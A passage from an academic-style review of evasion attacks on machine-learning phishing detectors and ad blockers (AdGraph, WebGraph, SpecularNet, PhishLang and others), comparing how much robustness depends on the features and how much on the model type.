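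*PhishingWebsites* (Mohammad, McCluskey and Thabtah, 2016) lists only two possible values, -1 and +1, for 22 of its 30 features. These include domain age, page rank and the DNS record, which the price list lets an attacker move to the halfway value of 0 for 4 units, even under the strict prices. No site in the collection has a 0 for any of these 22 features. In logistic regression, moving a feature to 0 gains the attacker half the benefit of a full change. A tree's threshold between -1 and +1 usually lies at exactly 0, so a 0 may count as benign or as phishing-like, depending on how the software treats ties. Some pages may therefore have got past logistic regression through edits that no real site could make.

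This matters less for the results with all 30 features, where the three features that dominated the attacks on the gradient-boosted trees each take three values.

### How realistic the prices are

Allagan and colleagues chose the score for each edit themselves and describe it as a measure of difficulty, not money. They justify the scores mainly by arguing that phishing campaigns, with a median length of under 21 hours, are too short for slow changes. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe the 21 hours as an average, measured from the first victim's visit to the last, in a study of phishing that targeted only PayPal users. In their own study, they checked 286,237 phishing addresses every 30 minutes and found that sites stayed up for a median of 5.46 hours after detection and an average of 54 hours. Most sites disappear quickly, but a minority last for weeks and raise the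 average.

However, a phisher who breaks into an established website gets its slow features, such as age, traffic and page rank, all at once, even if the phishing page is short-lived. The pages in the DeltaPhish collection are examples of this. Under the price list, each of these features would be priced separately, or could not be changed at all under the strict prices.

Allagan and colleagues may underestimate how hard the certificate feature is to change. They count it as a surface feature because anyone can install a free certificate within a day. But the collection's rule gives the benign value only to a certificate that is at least a year old and comes from a trusted issuer, so a new one would not qualify. When the researchers reclassified the certificate as a semi-domain feature, the median rose from 2 to 3 with eight features and stayed at 2 with all 30, where the attacker could change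 other surface features instead.

The rule is now obsolete. It belongs to a set of extraction rules that Mohammad, Thabtah and McCluskey (2015), in *Phishing Websites Dataset*, trace to their 2012 article. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), where browser makers and certificate issuers set common standards, has approved cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The limit fell to 200 days on March 15, 2026, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate*, so a newly issued certificate can no longer reach the age of one year. A detector that kept the rule would soon stop assigning the benign value to any legitimate site.

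A newer collection such as *PhreshPhish* (2025) would make a better test. It is much larger, and its benchmarks use more realistic proportions of phishing pages than Mohammad and McCluskey's collection, in which 44% of the sites are phishing. An experimenter would have to choose new features and estimate how hard each is to change, and the three features that dominate here might not be the most important ones in the new data.

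Allagan and colleagues did not test a deep network, so their four equal medians do not show whether shallow models resist evasion better than deep ones. Yadav and colleagues attacked a network on the same collection, but their attack budgets cannot be converted to the scale used for these medians. Running the uniform-cost search on a network would be straightforward, since it needs only the model's predicted labels.

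## Detectors that read request graphs, page structure or images

Allagan and colleagues compared four models on the same features, so their results don't show how much a defender could gain by changing the features. Researchers studying ad and tracker blocking have changed the features while keeping the same kind of classifier. Several newer phishing detectors change both the model and the input, which makes it harder to tell why they resist an attack.

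### One kind of classifier, two sets of features

When a browser opens a page, the page's elements and scripts request more files, many of them from advertising and tracking companies. *AdGraph* (2018) describes a blocker that records this activity as a graph. The nodes are elements, scripts and requests, and the edges record relationships between them, such as a script creating an element. The blocker computes 65 features for each request, and a random forest uses them to decide whether to block it. Content features describe the request itself, such as the length of its address, while structural features describe its place in the graph, such as its number of connections. *AdGraph* reports an accuracy of 95.33%.

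Siby, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *WebGraph*, rebuilt AdGraph and tested it on pages from 10,000 websites. They describe their classifier only as a decision tree classifier that closely follows AdGraph's design, so it may be a forest or a single tree. Their second detector, WebGraph, drops the content features and adds features about the flow of information, such as how often a script reads or writes cookies and whether an identifier that one company stored in the browser appears in a request to another company. Trackers can't easily stop sharing identifiers, because that is how they follow a user between sites.

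In the first attack, a tracking company randomly changed the addresses of its own requests without seeing the detector's output. In a stronger version, the owner of the visited site also let the company use an address under the site's own domain, as some real trackers already do. The table gives the share of altered requests that got past each detector. The false positive rates are approximate and were calculated from the published accuracy, precision and detection rates. A dash means that Siby and colleagues report no result.

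| Detector and features | Accuracy | Detection rate | False positive rate (calculated) | Attack success without help | Attack success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdGraph: content, structure | 92.3% | 92.1% | 8% | 8.7% | 96.6% |
| AdGraph: structure | 80.2% | 82.4% | 21% | – | – |
| WebGraph: content, structure, flow | 94.3% | 94.1% | 6% | – | – |
| WebGraph: structure, flow | 86.9% | 90.0% | 15% | – | 8.3% |

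With the site owner's help, the attacker got nearly every altered request past AdGraph but only about one in twelve past WebGraph. Both detectors use the same kind of classifier, so the features must explain most of the difference.

AdGraph's three most informative features were the length of the address, whether it lies under the visited site's domain, and whether it belongs to another company. Together they provided 37% of the information gain, a measure of how well the trees' tests separate the classes. Moving a tracker to the site's own domain changes two of the three. WebGraph's top three features provided only 18%, and none of them describes the address directly. The attack still had some effect on WebGraph because some of the flow features depend on shared identifiers inside addresses.

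The change of features also made WebGraph wrongly flag about twice as many benign requests as AdGraph, and blocking a benign request can break a page. But the extra false positives could hardly explain the fall in attack success from 97% to 8%. WebGraph was most accurate when it kept the content features as well, but Siby and colleagues did not attack that version, so it is unclear whether the flow features would have protected it or it would have been nearly as easy to evade as AdGraph.

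### Attacks aimed at the graph

An attack that mainly changes addresses can do little against a detector that mostly ignores them. Siby and colleagues therefore also tested an attacker who could query WebGraph without limit and change the graph itself by adding resources, rearranging chains of requests or disguising shared identifiers. They ran this attack on 100 of the smaller pages and allowed each graph to grow by up to 20%. On average, the attacker got 52% of its flagged resources past WebGraph, although results varied widely between pages.

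The attack also had side effects, because adding one node can change the features of many others. On 45 pages, WebGraph began to flag resources it had previously passed, some of which belonged to the site or to other companies. There were only 13 pages on which the attacker got everything through without side effects. Reviewers checked 21 of the pages with side effects and found that the new blocking would cause serious problems on three and minor ones on two.

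These figures may be too high or too low. The researchers edited the graph in a simulation and did not rebuild the pages, so a real tracker might find some of the changes impractical. Their search also chose the best single change at each step, so it could have missed better combinations. Changes to the flow of identifiers worked better than adding resources, partly because WebGraph recognises only some ways of encoding an identifier. Tracking every flow of information inside a browser would close some of these gaps, but it can slow the browser down by a factor of 100 or more.

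Siby and colleagues also compared WebGraph with the version of AdGraph that uses only structural features, against an attacker who could only add resources. The attacker got more than half of its resources through on 44 pages with AdGraph and 30 with WebGraph, but also caused unwanted blocking on 66 pages with AdGraph and 47 with WebGraph. Siby and colleagues did not consider either detector clearly more robust. With neither detector using content features, the difference between them was much smaller than the gap between 97% and 8%.

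Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Eluding ML-based Adblockers With Actionable Adversarial Examples*, attacked AdGraph's random forest from the position of a website that wants its advertisements to appear. Four of AdGraph's six developers took part. The attacker knew the features and the training data and could query the forest for its classifications. The researchers trained a neural network as a substitute for the forest, which it matched on 90% of test requests, and used the network's gradient to guide the attack.

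The attack changed up to 19 of the 65 features. In each round, the program calculated new feature values, edited the page to produce them, ran the feature extractor again and checked the forest's verdict. The repeated extraction takes care of side effects. These are the success rates on 2,000 advertisement requests:

| Method | All 19 features | Address features only | Structural features only |
|---|---|---|---|
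| Random changes, one round | 33% | 19% | 33% |
| Gradient of the substitute, one round | 33% | 25% | 32% |
| Gradient of the substitute, up to 20 rounds | 81% | 66% | 59% |

In a single round, changes guided by the substitute model's gradient did hardly better than random ones. Most of the gain came with further rounds, in which the attacker checked the real features and the forest's classification after each edit. Zhu and colleagues did not test random changes over 20 rounds, so how much the gradient contributed is unclear. An attacker who can repeatedly check a page may not need a good substitute model.

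The 81% success rate covers only advertisements written directly into a page's HTML, which make up about 60% of the advertisements AdGraph detects. If the attack had no effect on the others, it would unblock about half of all detected advertisements. An earlier version of the attack, *A4* (2020), succeeded about 60% of the time.

Structural changes alone defeated AdGraph's forest 59% of the time, even though it still had its content features. Attackers can therefore exploit structure even though it is harder to edit than a web address. WebGraph's 52% can't be compared directly with this figure, because the two attacks were measured differently, on different pages, and with different powers for the attacker.

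### A deep network that reads page structure

Song, Casas and Meo (2026), in *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet*, built a phishing detector that doesn't need hand-made features. SpecularNet takes as input the letters of the domain name and the tree formed by the page's nested HTML elements. It uses each element's type and attribute names but not the page's text or the attributes' values, so its input shows that a page contains a link but not where the link leads.

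The network passes information up the tree, from each element to the one that contains it, up to the root. It then passes information back down to reconstruct the original description of each element. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of benign pages and poor reconstruction of phishing pages. The final classification combines the size of the reconstruction error with the output of a small network that analyzes the pattern of errors.

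SpecularNet, trained on pages from 2021, was 93.9% accurate on 10,000 pages from 2023 and 81.3% accurate on 6,000 sites collected in January 2026. Other deep networks trained on the same data were between 52.0% and 88.4% accurate on the 2023 pages. The least accurate was HTMLPhish, an earlier network by Opara's team that reads HTML as text. The wide range suggests that depth is a poor predictor of accuracy on new pages, though these networks differ in design as well as input. Design affected SpecularNet's accuracy, which fell to 90.1% when the domain name was removed and to 82.1% when ordinary graph layers replaced the reconstruction stage.

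To test SpecularNet against evasion, Song and colleagues used altered phishing pages from the SpacePhish project. They report these results, in percent:

| Pages | Zenodo | DeltaPhish |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.9 | 90.8 |
| Simple attack | 94.9 | 83.7 |
| Advanced attack | 94.4 | 73.5 |

Song and colleagues did not adapt the attack to SpecularNet. They used existing altered pages from the SpacePhish repository, which were designed to change features such as the object ratio. Their stated threat model also excludes an attacker who knows the network and redesigns the page freely. The test therefore shows how SpecularNet performs on edits meant for other detectors.

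Much of the difference between the two collections is probably due to what the network reads. On Zenodo, the SpacePhish edit to the HTML rewrote existing links, whose destinations SpecularNet ignores. On DeltaPhish, the edit added invisible links, each of which adds nodes to the tree. This explanation is a guess, because Song and colleagues do not say exactly which edits the "simple" and "advanced" samples contain.

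The SpecularNet paper calls its network robust overall by comparing it with some of the detectors worst affected by SpacePhish attacks, which had lost up to 50% of their accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' random forest with all features lost 18 points on DeltaPhish under the combined low-effort edit. SpecularNet lost 17 under the advanced attack, which was not designed against it. The tests may not have used the same edits, but they give no sign that the deep network was more robust than the forest.

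Song and colleagues also argue that page structure is hard to manipulate without spoiling a page's appearance. But Montaruli and colleagues added invisible elements that left pages looking and working as before. An attacker who could see SpecularNet's score might find similar edits that change it, so SpecularNet would have to be tested against such an attacker before anyone could claim it is robust.

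Researchers could also test whether depth itself helps by giving a random forest numbers that summarise the same page trees. *Wide-AdGraph* (2020) made a similar comparison, trying a random forest and a deep network on the same features from a graph of trackers. The forest did slightly better, but the comparison used only unaltered data, so it does not show which would resist evasion better.

### Source text and images

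Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, in *PhishLang*, use a small language model, MobileBERT, that runs inside the browser. A parser first extracts scripts and the parts of the HTML that visitors read or use, such as forms, links and headings, and discards most of the code that only controls layout. The model then processes the result as text.

They tried nine language models on this same input. On unaltered pages, accuracy ranged from 62% for FastText, a shallow model, to 97% for Llama 2. MobileBERT reached 96%, but GPT-2, also a deep network, reached only 68%, so depth alone can't explain the differences.

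Saha Roy and Nilizadeh also tested 16 kinds of page edit that leave the layout unchanged. They report that PhishLang resisted most of them from the start, and they developed six countermeasures for the rest. Some countermeasures retrain the model on altered pages, and others change the parser. A better parser can make a detector more robust without changing the classifier, because edits that the parser removes never reach the model. The same fix might help a random forest whose feature extractor fails to remove those edits.

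Detectors that read images have different weaknesses. Changing a page's HTML without changing its appearance has no effect on a detector, shallow or deep, that reads only a screenshot. Song and colleagues left such detectors out of their attack for this reason.

Image detectors can fail badly when the attacker changes the image. *AdVersarial* (2018) describes attacks on ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. According to Zhu and colleagues, it shows that changes too small for a person to notice can easily fool these blockers. Chrome's screenshot network had the same weakness. These networks would rank above any model that reads HTML if the test used only HTML edits, but below it if the test used only image edits.

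Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *From ML to LLM*, compared detectors that differ in almost every respect. Their program, PhishOracle, takes a legitimate page and adds typical phishing features to it. They gave the resulting pages to three detectors:

- the Stack model, which combines tree models and reads features of the address and HTML
- Phishpedia, which uses neural networks to recognise the imitated brand from a screenshot
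- Gemini Pro Vision, an early multimodal language model from Google, which can read images as well as text.

Many of the pages evaded the Stack model and Phishpedia, and many also deceived people in a user study. Gemini Pro Vision was robust, but depth can't explain its success, because Phishpedia also uses deep networks and failed on many pages. Gemini had a different input and far more training data, and Kulkarni and colleagues did not design the pages specifically to fool it.

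Unlike the SpacePhish attacks, PhishOracle starts with a benign page and makes it malicious, so most of the page still has the features of a legitimate site. This tests whether a detector can spot a good imitation, but it doesn't measure how easily a phisher could disguise a page that the detector has already caught.

### Thirty-five combinations of model and features

An older study, *An Evasion Attack against ML-based Phishing URL Detectors* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2020), better separates the effect of the model from the effect of its input. It covers 35 shallow detectors, made by training seven kinds of model on each of five feature sets, and six deep networks that learn directly from a URL's characters or words. On unaltered data, average accuracy was 95.2% for the shallow detectors and 97.7% for the deep networks.

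In this blind attack, a program generated 30,000 addresses that imitate those of well-known companies, and every detector received the same set. The table gives the percentage that each shallow model classified as benign, so lower is better for the defender.

| Features | Random forest | Decision tree | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | XGBoost | LightGBM | Average |
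|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character sequences | 73 | 56 | 53 | 54 | 76 | 59 | 66 | 62 |
| Words | 72 | 69 | 67 | 66 | 77 | 64 | 67 | 69 |
| Pairs of words | 72 | 69 | 65 | 68 | 76 | 67 | 67 | 69 |
| Words, by part of the address | 71 | 73 | 74 | 88 | 67 | 77 | 79 | 76 |
| Hand-made counts | 60 | 70 | 70 | 49 | 62 | 51 | 47 | 59 |
| Average | 70 | 67 | 66 | 65 | 72 | 64 | 65 | 67 |

Average rates differ by at most 8 points across the seven models and by at most 17 across the five feature sets. The features account for about 44% of the variance among the 35 rates, and the model accounts for about 9%. The other 47% comes from particular combinations of the two and from chance.

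Logistic regression's error rate varied widely with the features it used. It missed 49% of the addresses with hand-made counts and 88% with words grouped by the part of the address they appeared in, the worst result in the table. It did better than the random forest on four of the five feature sets, the reverse of the usual order in the SpacePhish experiments. A general ranking of these two models would have to specify which features they use.

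Models that use hand-made counts, such as the number of digits or special characters, appear to resist the attack best, but they also flagged 40% of the legitimate addresses that the program had imitated. Sabir and colleagues therefore do not trust the result. The advantage might disappear at equal false positive rates, so the study gives little reason to prefer hand-made features to those learned from text.

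The deep networks missed 68% of the addresses on average, and the shallow models missed 67%. The deep networks' miss rate varied with their input, from 58% for one that read only characters to 80% for one that read words and special characters. Among models that read characters, which are the closest comparison because their inputs were similar, the two deep networks missed an average of 63% and the seven shallow models 62%, a negligible difference.

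The deep networks did better than the shallow models against a different attack. DeepPhish, an earlier program that uses a neural network to generate phishing addresses, got 14% of its addresses past the deep networks and 26% past the shallow models, so which group did better depended on the attack as well as the features. The shares of variance above might also change if the attacker adapted the addresses to each detector.

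No one has published a similar grid for the web-page detectors in this section. SpecularNet, PhishLang and Phishpedia are all deep models, and AdGraph and WebGraph use shallow ones, but these systems take different inputs and were tested against different attacks. If one of the deep networks outperforms a forest on hand-made features, its input could be the whole reason. Such an effect can be large. In the AdGraph experiment, new features cut the success rate of one attack by 88 percentage points without switching to a deep model.
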